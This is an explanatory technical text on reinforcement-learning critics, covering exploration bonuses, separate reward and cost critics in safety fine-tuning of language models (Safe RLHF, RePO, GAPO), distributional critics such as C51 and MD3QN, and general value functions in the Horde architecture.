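EIPO's constraint seems to matter more than having two policies. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) also separates exploration from exploitation, and uses a penalty to keep the two policies similar. Chen and colleagues adapted this method to the RND bonus without adding EIPO's constraint. Measured against the agent without a bonus, the adapted method did no better than a version of RND with rescaled task rewards. It also did badly on the games where RND helps most. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores about 1, it averaged 1.5, compared with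 427 for the rescaled RND and 436 for EIPO, though the last two have very wide error margins.

Chen and colleagues also tried reducing the bonus gradually during training, which gives the actor time to adjust. The gradual reduction beat plain RND, but EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating it, probably because games differ in when exploration is needed. In most games, EIPO put more weight on the task as training went on. In Carnival, by contrast, the score jumped near the end of training as EIPO put more weight on the bonus.

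## Reward and cost critics in language-model fine-tuning

An exploration bonus adds a second term to the task reward. Language-model developers often want to subtract a cost for harmful answers instead, and some use a separate critic for that cost.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model scores only finished answers, so it gives no reward for tokens before the last. A critic therefore estimates, for each unfinished answer, what the finished one will score. PPO then makes a token more likely if the answer turns out better than the critic had estimated.

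A single reward model works badly when people want two things that conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. An annotator picking the better answer must weigh helpfulness against safety, and the reward model learns only from the resulting choice.

### Two scores and a moving weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated helpfulness and harmlessness as separate aims from the start. Their annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for each aim.

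The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. It gives the probability that people find answer y₁ more helpful than answer y₂ as

σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The cost model C learns from comparisons in the same way, predicting which of two answers is more harmful. It also learns from the safety labels, which push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero. Comparisons alone would determine only the differences between scores, so no particular score would separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

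Training then maximizes the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. To enforce it, they use a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on the cost that changes during training:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed of the change. Suppose that λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. An average cost of −1 is too high, so λ rises to about 1.08. An average cost of −5 is comfortably below the limit, so λ falls to about 0.92.

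Each token has one advantage for reward, A_R, and one for cost, A_C, so the method needs a critic for each. Apart from PPO's usual limit on the size of an update, the language model trains on the combined advantage

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the two weights adding up to 1, however large λ becomes.

For example, suppose that a user asks for instructions that could be misused, and that the critics give these estimates:

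| Answer so far | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| "Sure, here is how" | 1.6 | −0.1 |

If we treat the phrase as one step and ignore discounting, its reward advantage is 0.6 and its cost advantage is 0.9. The effect on training depends on the multiplier:

| λ | Combined advantage | Effect on the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.6 − 0.45) / 1.5 = 0.1 | More likely |
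| 2 | (0.6 − 1.8) / 3 = −0.4 | Less likely |

The effect changes direction at λ = 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The critics' estimates are the same in both rows, so a developer could see that the model stopped using the phrase because the weight on harm rose, not because the phrase had become less helpful.

### What the two critics record

The words "Sure, here is how" are harmless in themselves, but their expected cost is high because of what tends to follow them. Like any stored value, the −0.1 doesn't show what the harmful content is or where in the answer it comes.

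The two labels are also broad. The cost model combines all 14 categories of harm into one number, so a cost of 2 could stand for a leaked address, a racial insult or encouragement to hurt an animal. Helpfulness likewise combines clarity, relevance and quality. Two critics keep harm and helpfulness separate, but they can't separate reasons that annotators merged in a single ranking.

There is also a third term, which belongs to neither label. RLHF usually penalizes the model for drifting away from the original, because a model that drifts too far can learn to write nonsense that happens to score well. For each token, the penalty is βk, where β is a fixed strength and k is the logarithm of the token's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the original. Some critic has to account for this penalty. Dai and colleagues charge half of it to each:

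reward at each token: r − (β/2)k

cost at each token: c + (β/2)k

If we combine these in the same way as the advantages, we get

(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)k

so the strength of the penalty doesn't depend on λ. If they had charged all of it to the reward, the penalty would have been βk/(1 + λ), and the model would have been freer to drift whenever the multiplier rose. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, charge the full penalty to both critics, which is also independent of λ but twice as strong for the same β.

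This bookkeeping is sensible for training, but it makes the critics harder to interpret. Suppose β is 0.1 and the values of k over the rest of an answer will add up to 10. Each critic then includes a penalty of 0.5. If the cost model will give the finished answer −0.3 on average, a safe score because it is below zero, the cost critic's estimate is 0.2, which looks unsafe. A third head for the penalty would avoid this confusion, much as SAC-D uses a separate head for the entropy bonus.

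### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, for three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. The model's Elo ratings, calculated from human judges' paired comparisons of answers, rose by about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

These gains come from the whole procedure, which included new answers and new labels in each round. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

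The Safe RLHF paper reports a narrower comparison, in which annotators gave one overall preference for each pair from the first round and a model was trained on those preferences with ordinary PPO. This model became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65 per cent of the time when giving a single verdict, compared with 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety. Asking separate questions therefore produced more consistent data before any critic was involved.

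In another comparison, Dai and colleagues kept both models but combined their scores into one reward, R − νC, and tried seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below Safe RLHF's.

A moving weight on cost can also shrink too early. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to a version of Mistral-7B that already gave harmless answers to 69.24 per cent of test prompts, and after training it did so for 68.35 per cent. They suspect that the model already came close to meeting the cost limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and the cost hardly influenced training. If so, the method worked as designed, since it aims only to meet the limit, not to reduce cost further.

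### Doubts about the cost model

A cost critic learns to predict the cost model's score, so it inherits the cost model's mistakes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. In one of the paper's examples, a writer asks how a character could pick a lock and is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The cost model scored this answer 0.80, and scores above zero count as unsafe.

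They also blame the way the cost model learns. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so five answers give ten comparisons and five labels. The comparisons could therefore push a safe answer's score above zero merely because the other answers are even safer.

This argument depends on how often each label counts. In Dai and colleagues' loss, every comparison includes the labels of both answers, so comparisons don't outnumber labels. Suppose the score of the most harmful of several safe answers has risen to exactly zero while the others are still below zero. Each comparison with a safer answer pushes its score up with a force of less than 1/2, and the accompanying label pushes it down with a force of exactly 1/2. The score therefore falls back below zero if the cost model can score each answer independently. A real network can't quite do that,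 and this calculation doesn't rule out sensitivity to keywords, which is a separate fault.

The size of the fault is unclear. Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, and compared it with the old one on Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. The new model marked 786 answers as safe, and human experts agreed about 714 of them. The old model marked only 94 as safe, so it must have rejected more than 600 answers that the experts accepted. But in a test by Peng and colleagues on different prompts, a published Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.58 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. Dai and colleagues reported that their cost models classified 84 to 96 per cent of test answers correctly. The different prompts could explain some of the gap between Pandit's and Peng's results, but probably not all of it, so the two groups may have applied the scores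 differently.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. The resulting language model won 59 per cent of human comparisons with Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54 per cent for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. Since they changed the cost model and the penalty together, these figures don't show how much a better cost score contributed.

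### Averages that hide unsafe answers

Even with an accurate cost model, a language model can meet a limit on average cost while still giving some unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), trains the language model on the reward advantage alone if a finished answer is safe. If the answer is unsafe, the model trains on the same combination as in Safe RLHF, with a weight λ that can rise but never fall. Suppose again that a token has a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.9, with λ at 2. The token gets 0.6 in a safe answer and −0.4 in an unsafe one.

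The table shows the share of safe answers according to the cost model and according to GPT-4.

| Starting model | Method | Cost model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% |

GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts and was much stricter, but both measures favour RePO. The cost critic still predicts an average, so it assigns −2.5 both to an unfinished answer that is equally likely to end with a cost of −10 or 5 and to one that always ends at −2.5. RePO can distinguish these cases only because it uses the finished answer's score.

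### Newer ways to combine the objectives

Safe RLHF combines its objectives by weighting their advantages. Li and colleagues' Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO) combines gradients instead. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would improve that objective fastest. GAPO builds on an older algorithm, multiple-gradient descent, which finds a weighted average of the gradients that improves every objective at once, if such a direction exists.

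In a hypothetical network with two weights, the gradient for helpfulness might be (4, 0) and the gradient for harmlessness (0, 1). Multiple-gradient descent uses the shortest weighted average of the two, about (0.24, 0.94). A small step in this direction improves both objectives by the same amount, which holds back an objective with a lot of room to improve. GAPO first rescales each gradient, in its simplest version to a length of 1. The shortest weighted average is then (0.5, 0.5), and helpfulness improves four times as fast as harmlessness.

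On the Mistral model, the results were as follows, with higher scores better in every column.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

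The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. The same reward and cost models supplied the training signal and scored the results, which favours methods that exploit those models' quirks. But GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use a critic with one head, and so one advantage, for each preference, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), is meant to stop training from stalling when the preferences pull equally hard in different directions. If a token is bad for one preference but good for the others taken together, PLC shrinks the objection. It multiplies the negative advantage by

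m = 2 / (1 + e^(S/τ))

where S is the weighted total of the other preferences' advantages, rescaled by the size of their weights, and τ sets how sharply the rule applies.

With two equally weighted preferences, S is the other preference's advantage. For a token with an advantage of 0.6 for helpfulness and −0.9 for harmlessness, an ordinary weighted sum gives 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, so the token becomes less likely. With τ at 0.5, PLC multiplies the −0.9 by about 0.46, which raises the total to about 0.09, so the token becomes more likely. With τ at 0.05, one of the settings that worked best in a test with humour and helpfulness, the −0.9 has almost no effect on the total.

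The harmlessness head still records the loss correctly, but it has little effect on the actor, so adding up the heads would give the wrong sign for what training encourages. Letting helpfulness override safety in this way also seems risky, although the reported results don't show any harm from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, judged by another language model, PLC scored 5.71 out of 10 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO.

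### Separate reward models or separate critics

Most of these methods use both separate reward models and separate critics, so it is easy to credit one with the other's benefits. The reward models determine what information the training signal contains. If annotators record only which answer is better overall, a critic can't recover how much of that preference was due to helpfulness. Whether the reward and cost scores stay separate during training depends on having separate critics.

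With fixed weights and perfect value estimates, using separate reward and cost critics would not change training, because their weighted advantages would sum to the advantage from a single critic for the combined score.

Separate reward and cost critics help when λ, the weight on cost, changes. Suppose an unfinished answer has an expected reward of 2 and an expected cost of 1. When λ is 0.5, a single critic for R − λC learns a value of 1.5. If λ then rises to 2, the correct value is 0, but the single critic will keep giving 1.5 until further training corrects it. Two critics give 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 immediately. They also allow rules like RePO's and PLC's, which sometimes drop or shrink one advantage and keep the other.

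The published comparisons all change something besides the number of critics, or leave that number alone:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Safe RLHF and training on one overall preference | Annotation, scoring models, weighting and critics |
| Safe RLHF and a fixed sum of the two scores | Moving or fixed weight, and whether the scores are added before the critic |
| RePO and Safe RLHF | How the cost enters the update |
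| PLC with and without its lenient rule | The lenient rule only |

In the last comparison, PLC without the lenient rule still had a head for each preference, but its rewards levelled off much lower. Tan and colleagues' gains therefore come at least partly from how the method uses the separate advantages.

To isolate the effect of splitting the critic, researchers would need to compare one critic for the summed score with one head per score, while keeping the reward models, weights and drift penalty the same. They could then repeat the test with weights that change during training, which should give separate critics a clearer advantage. Huang and colleagues ran the fixed-weight test on their walking robot and found that six heads learned faster than one.

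The evidence for keeping the preferences themselves separate is clearer. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, compared a model trained on pooled preferences for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness with one that had a separate output layer for each. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a critic. Averaging the three layers' outputs gave scores of 0.639 for helpfulness, 0.369 for honesty and 0.248 for truthfulness. The pooled model scored 0.604, 0.306 and 0.201, only slightly above the original model's 0.580, 0.304 and 0.189.

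The difference was much larger on a subset of the data where the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed:

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5800 | 0.3042 |
| Pooled preferences | 0.3397 | 0.0734 |
| One output layer, weighted objectives | 0.6125 | 0.3386 |
| Separate models, averaged afterwards | 0.6071 | 0.3495 |
| Separate output layers, averaged | 0.6123 | 0.3527 |

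Pooling the conflicting preferences left the model far worse than before on both qualities. All three methods that labelled the preferences avoided this, including the one with a single output layer. Most of the benefit here seems to come from the labelling rather than from giving each preference its own part of the network.

Many current reinforcement learning methods use no critic. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (Adams, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, GRPO, as the standard choice where a program can check the answers. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so designers who want to keep reward sources separate have to split the reward itself, for example into one score for format and another for accuracy.

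## Return distributions and why they do not record sources

Most of the critics described so far predict an average, which can hide very different outcomes. Safe RLHF's cost critic, for example, averages over safe and unsafe endings to the same answer. Distributional reinforcement learning avoids this by estimating the return distribution, which is the probability of each total reward that may follow a state. This distribution contains more information than a single value, but it doesn't record which source the reward comes from.

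### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write Z(s, a) for the return, the discounted total that follows action a in state s. Because the return can differ from one episode to the next, Z is a random quantity. It satisfies

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′)

where =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same distribution. The reward R, the next state S′, the next action A′ and the return from there can all be random. Averaging both sides gives the ordinary equation for Q-values.

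Nothing in the original corridor is random, so K has a return of 11.7 with certainty, and the distribution adds nothing to the value. Now suppose that the chest at G is empty half the time and otherwise gives 20 in gold. The values stay the same, but each state now has two possible returns:

| State | Value | Return if the chest is empty | Return if it is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 | 20 |
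| D | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| K | 11.7 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| S | 10.53 | 3.24 | 17.82 |

The probabilities describe chance in the environment and in the policy, not the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates.

For a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to the true distribution. If the agent is still looking for the best policy, its averages converge but its distributions may not. Suppose one action always gives 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so an agent that keeps changing how it breaks the tie also keeps changing the distribution it stores for the preceding state.

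### Fixed totals or fixed probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues' agent, C51, has 51 outputs for each action. Each output is the probability of one fixed total, and the totals are evenly spaced from −10 to 10. To update, C51 multiplies every total for the next state by the discount factor and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the fixed totals, so C51 divides each probability between the two nearest ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, for example, a total of 3.2 becomes 3.88. C51 then gives 30 per cent of that total's probability to 3.6 and 70 per cent to 4.0, which keeps the average at 3.88.

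Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fix the probabilities instead and have the network learn the totals. With 200 outputs, each one stands for a probability of 1/200. To estimate the total that the return stays below nine times in ten, their update raises the estimate by 0.9α when a sampled return is higher and lowers it by 0.1α when a sampled return is lower. These changes balance when nine samples in ten are below the estimate. The method doesn't need a range of totals chosen in advance.

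Over 57 Atari games, the median score was 79 per cent of the human score for DQN, 178 per cent for C51 and 211 per cent for the quantile agent. Both distributional agents still choose the action with the highest average return, so the rest of the distribution does not directly affect their decisions. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that it helps by making learning more stable and giving the network more to predict.

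### Alternatives and parts

People might mistake a return distribution for a record of sources because both replace one number with many, and both use a network with several outputs per action. The usual argument for distributions also sounds like an argument for keeping reasons separate. In an article about C51, DeepMind (2017) recommended keeping "separate predictions for these vastly different outcomes" instead of averaging them.

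Only one of the possible outcomes happens in any episode, but a single episode can include reward from every source. C51's outputs for an action are probabilities that add up to 1, while the outputs of a critic split by source are amounts of reward that add up to the Q-value.

Four rooms show that neither record can replace the other. Each pair below gives the undiscounted amounts of food and gold, in that order, that an agent collects after entering. Where two outcomes are possible, they are equally likely.

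| Room | What the agent collects | Component values | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold room | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | always 10 |
| Food room | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | always 10 |
| Either-or room | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | always 10 |
| All-or-nothing room | (10, 10) or (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 20 or 0 |

The gold room and the food room have identical return distributions but different component values. Any calculation from the distribution gives the same answer for both rooms, so it can't recover the source of the reward, no matter how many bins the critic has or how long it trains. The component values don't determine the distribution either, because the either-or room and the all-or-nothing room have the same component values but different distributions. The two records must match only in the total value, which is 10 for all four rooms.

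The same limit applies to newer distributional critics. *Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026) estimates how likely an action is given each possible return, instead of how likely each return is given an action. Its critic compares well with four earlier distributional critics, but it would put a return of 10 from food and a return of 10 from gold in the same bin.

### What peaks in a distribution suggest

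Separate peaks in a return distribution can give useful information about possible outcomes, but they don't identify reward sources. In Space Invaders, C51 assigned a significant probability to a return of zero for actions that fired the laser too early, which eventually lost the game. It assigned the rest of the probability to the higher returns from surviving.

A single reward source can produce several peaks in the return distribution. Dabney and colleagues built a windy grid of two rooms where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Random moves sometimes delay the agent, and with a discount factor of 0.99, arriving 20 steps later reduces the return by about 18 per cent. The distribution of returns from the first room therefore has several peaks. In Pong, C51's distribution had two peaks over five consecutive frames because the agent couldn't observe exactly when the game would award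 a point.

Several sources can also share one peak. In the original corridor, K's single return of 11.7 includes both food and gold.

Sometimes each peak corresponds to one source. If an agent at the earlier fork goes left or right at random, it gets 4 in food or 10 in gold, so the distribution has one peak at 4 and another at 10. Someone who knows the size of each reward can label the peaks correctly. But the labels come from that person's knowledge, since the distribution would be the same if the food were worth 10 and the gold 4.

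Even the shape of a peak can be misleading. Bellemare and colleagues found that C51's distributions were often close to a bell curve although the games were deterministic, which they attribute to the fixed totals. The update in the example above turned a guaranteed return of 3.88 into a mixture of 3.6 and 4.0, and repeated updates spread the probability further.

### Keeping both records

A designer could give each source its own return distribution. This would distinguish the gold room from the food room, but not the either-or room from the all-or-nothing room, because in both of those the food and the gold are each 0 or 10 with even odds. Treating the two sources as independent, as Lin and colleagues do in their learned split, would give totals of 0, 10 and 20 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which is wrong for both rooms.

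Only the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of food and gold, distinguishes all four rooms. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built MD3QN, an agent that learns this distribution, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021). Their Bellman equation is the same as before, except that the reward and the return are now lists with one entry per source. They prove that repeated updates converge to the true joint distribution for a fixed policy.

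MD3QN represents the distribution for each action by 200 equally likely points, each with one coordinate per source. To compute targets, it takes the next state's points, multiplies them by the discount factor and adds the reward from each source. It uses the next action with the highest average total for every source, so it meets the same-policy condition. In the corridor with the unreliable chest, the points (food, gold) would move back like this:

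- F has (0, 0) and (0, 20).
- D has (4, 0) and (4, 18).
- K has (3.6, 0) and (3.6, 16.2).

The record at K now shows that the food is certain and the gold depends on chance. The distribution of totals, 3.6 or 19.8, would not show this.

Training has to move the whole set of predicted points towards the whole set of targets. For this, MD3QN minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

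MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are predicted points, y and y′ are target points, and k measures similarity and is higher for points closer together. The middle term pulls predictions towards the targets, and the first term stops them from all gathering in one place.

Zhang and colleagues tested MD3QN in mazes with an agent that moved at random. In one maze, collecting either reward cut the agent off from the other, much as in the either-or room. In another, the agent got both rewards or neither, as in the all-or-nothing room. MD3QN's points closely matched the true joint distribution in both, although its input was only an image of the maze.

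The joint distribution matters most when a task needs several things at once. Suppose an agent needs at least 5 food and 5 gold. Its chance of success is zero in the either-or room and one half in the all-or-nothing room, but an agent with only separate distributions for food and gold can't tell which room to choose. In a maze where the agent needed enough of each of three colours of reward, MD3QN succeeded significantly more often than two agents that used only the separate distribution for each colour.

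On six Atari games, MD3QN matched or beat HRA, but in several it did no better than MMDQN, a similar agent that learns only the distribution of the total return. Zhang and colleagues suspect that good play in these games doesn't depend on the joint distribution. This is plausible because the agent chose actions by their average total return, which doesn't depend on how the sources are related.

The joint distribution can hint that earning one reward is a means to earning another. In Gopher, the player scores for filling holes and for killing the monster. MD3QN's returns from the two sources rose and fell together. Zhang and colleagues explain that the player has to fill holes to kill the monster. But the correlation alone doesn't show which event leads to the other, or whether both depend on staying alive longer.

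### What the joint distribution costs

C51 trained at about 75 per cent of DQN's speed, a modest slowdown for 51 outputs per action. Extending its fixed totals to a joint distribution takes much more computation, because the network needs a probability for every combination of bins. The table gives the number of outputs for each action.

| Sources | Averages only | 51 bins for each source separately | 200 joint points | Joint grid with 51 bins per source |
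|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51 | 200 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 102 | 400 | 2,601 |
| 3 | 3 | 153 | 600 | 132,651 |
| 6 | 6 | 306 | 1,200 | about 17.6 billion |

A grid is therefore out of the question for Huang and colleagues' walking robot, whose reward has six terms.

*Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error of a grid of m points for d reward sources. The bound shrinks as the number of bins per source, m^(1/d), grows. A grid of 2,601 points has 51 bins per source for two sources, about 14 for three and fewer than 4 for six. For equally likely points, the paper's error bound grows only polynomially with the number of sources. This bound applies to an algorithm that is given a model of the environment, and the paper has no such guarantee for algorithms like MD3QN, which learn from experience.

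Wiltzer and colleagues found a grid method that provably converges when learning from experience. The usual proof fails with two or more sources because fitting an average of two distributions to the grid no longer gives the average of the two fitted distributions. Their method restores this property by allowing some of the grid's "probabilities" to be negative, as long as they add up to 1.

In simulations with two sources, the grid became much more accurate with more points. The movable points did well when there were few of them but improved little with more, perhaps because they got stuck in poor positions. With three sources, the grid could still be more accurate than the movable points, but it needed many more points.

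Some important uses need only two sources, such as keeping a reward separate from a safety cost. For a language model, the joint distribution could show whether the most helpful answers are also the most harmful, which separate critics for reward and cost can't. The joint distribution also gives the return distribution for any weighting of the sources under the same policy. If food counted double, the either-or room would give 20 or 10 and the all-or-nothing room 30 or 0. The component values would give only the average, which is 15 for both rooms.

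### Newer methods

A simpler compromise is to learn a separate distribution for each source, without learning how the sources vary together. *Momba* (2026) tests a critic that does this and reports almost the same performance as with one that learns the distribution of the weighted total. A designer who wants values labelled by source and doesn't need the joint distribution may therefore lose little performance by learning the distributions separately.

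Other recent work makes joint distributions easier to compare. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) says that computing this distance directly is intractable for several sources. Standard exact methods can take time proportional to n³ log n to compare two sets of n points.

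Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, reduce the problem to one dimension by projecting the points onto L random lines, comparing the two sets along each line and averaging the results. This takes time proportional to L n log n. The either-or and all-or-nothing rooms would look the same along a line that measures only food, but would differ along one that weights food and gold equally. A variant that looks for the line along which the two sets differ most has been proven to converge under more general discounting, including a different discount factor for each source. The RND agent needed separate discount factors for its task reward and exploration bonus.

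Equally likely points also represent rare events poorly. With 200 points, the smallest probability above zero is 0.5 per cent, so a disaster with a probability of 0.1 per cent is either left out or looks at least five times as likely as it is. Haußmann and Kandemir (2026), in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also train a network that can generate any number of samples, using a method similar to the one behind image generators. On a test with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, it estimated the probability far better than critics with 128 points, but in simulated robot control its returns were only about the same as theirs.

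## General value functions and the Horde architecture

The critics described so far all predict reward or cost, or some part of it. The same learning methods can predict any other number that an agent can measure, such as how many steps it will take to open a door. Researchers call a prediction of this broader kind a general value function, or GVF. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, define one by four "question functions":

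- The policy π is the rule for choosing actions that the prediction assumes.
- The stopping rule γ gives the probability that the prediction continues when the agent arrives in a state.
- The cumulant c is the number to add up at each step, in place of reward.
- The terminal cumulant z is a number to add once, in the state where the prediction stops.

The value is then

q(s, a) = E[ c(S₁) + c(S₂) + … + c(S_T) + z(S_T) ]

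where S₁ is the state after action a, S₂ is the one after that, and T is the step at which the prediction stops. After the first action, the agent follows π. Ordinary values fit this definition because a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on the average as a 10 per cent chance of stopping at every step.

The agent carries on after a prediction stops. For a race, Sutton and colleagues suggest one prediction that stops at the halfway point and another that stops when the racer comes home for dinner.

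### Three questions about the corridor

Suppose that the corridor has the side room from the earlier example, one step from S and one step from D, but that the door is still locked. An agent that goes through the side room gets to the door without a key. Here are three questions written as GVFs:

| Question | Policy | Stopping rule | Cumulant | Terminal cumulant | Answer at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
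| How many steps until the door opens? | Forward through K | Stop on entering D | 1 per step | 0 | 2 |
| How much food is still to come, counting later food less? | Forward through K | 10% chance of stopping at each step, and always at G | Food reward | 0 | 3.24 |
| Will the door open if the agent doesn't fetch the key? | To the door without going to K first | Stop after trying the door | 0 | 1 if the agent is now at D, otherwise 0 | 0 |

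The second answer is the food component described earlier. A critic split by reward source is therefore a set of GVFs that share a policy and stopping rule but have different cumulants.

The third question is about a policy that the agent doesn't follow, so its answer can show whether the agent needs the key, which V(S) can't. If someone unlocked the door, the correct answer would change from 0 to 1, while V(S) would stay at 10.53.

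The third stopping rule needs a small extension. A failed attempt leaves the agent in the side room, where it already was, so a rule based only on the agent's current state can't distinguish trying the door from arriving in the room. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) lets the rule depend on the state, the action and the next state. In the paper's example, a prediction about a taxi stops when the taxi hits a wall, meaning it tries to move but stays in the same place.

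### What determines the quality of an answer

The question functions determine the correct answer, but an agent usually learns only an approximation. The quality of that approximation depends on what Sutton and colleagues call the answer functions. These are the features that describe the state and action to the learner, the policy that generates the experience, and a setting that controls how far back each update reaches.

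For example, if the features included only the distance to the door, K and the side room would look identical. The learned answer to the third question would be the same in both rooms, although the correct answers are 1 and 0. Better features would improve the answer without changing the question.

This separation makes a GVF testable. The agent can follow the policy, add up the cumulants and compare the total with the prediction. Sutton and colleagues propose GVFs as a general way for a robot to store knowledge, since the robot can check and correct each prediction from its own sensor readings.

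### Many demons and one stream of experience

Horde is an architecture for learning many GVFs in parallel. Each GVF has its own learner, called a demon, with its own question functions and weights. A prediction demon learns about a fixed policy. A control demon learns a policy that always selects the action with the highest estimated value, with the aim of maximizing the sum of its cumulants.

All the demons learn from the same stream of sensor readings and actions. A robot can follow only one policy at a time, so most demons have to learn off-policy, from experience that another policy produced. An agent wandering at random through the corridor can learn how many steps a direct walk to the door would take, because some of its random steps go toward the door.

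Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. One demon predicted how many time steps, each about 30 milliseconds long, the robot would take to reach an obstacle if it kept driving forward. Its cumulant was 1 per step, and its prediction stopped when the front proximity sensor passed a threshold. The robot meanwhile alternated between driving forward, reversing and resting. The demon's predictions closely matched the actual times in all three sensor ranges the paper reports.

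Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. After 338 trials on carpet, the researchers suspended the robot in the air, and after trial 534 they put it on a wooden floor. The demon's predictions became wrong after each change and then adapted to the new stopping time. It needed no signal that the floor had changed, because it adjusted its predictions using their errors.

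In the third experiment, eight control demons each learned to maximize a different sensor reading, such as wheel speed or the signal from the charging station. The robot chose randomly between turning left, turning right and stopping, with a bias towards repeating its last action. After 100,000 steps, or just under three hours, all eight policies were close to the best possible. The researchers measured this by pausing the learning and letting each policy control the robot 30 times, for 250 steps each time.

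A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps to become similarly competent. Training eight demons one after another would therefore take about 200,000 steps, twice as many as training them together. The advantage should grow with more demons, because they can all learn from the same experience, but this experiment had only eight.

The last experiment used a wider range of movements, with 27 combinations of wheel speeds. The robot chose among them at random for 8.5 hours as it drove around a pen with a bright light at one side. A control demon then learned from the recording to maximize the front light sensor's reading. When the researchers put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove straight to the light. Over seven test runs, the learned policy produced much higher light readings than the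 random policy.

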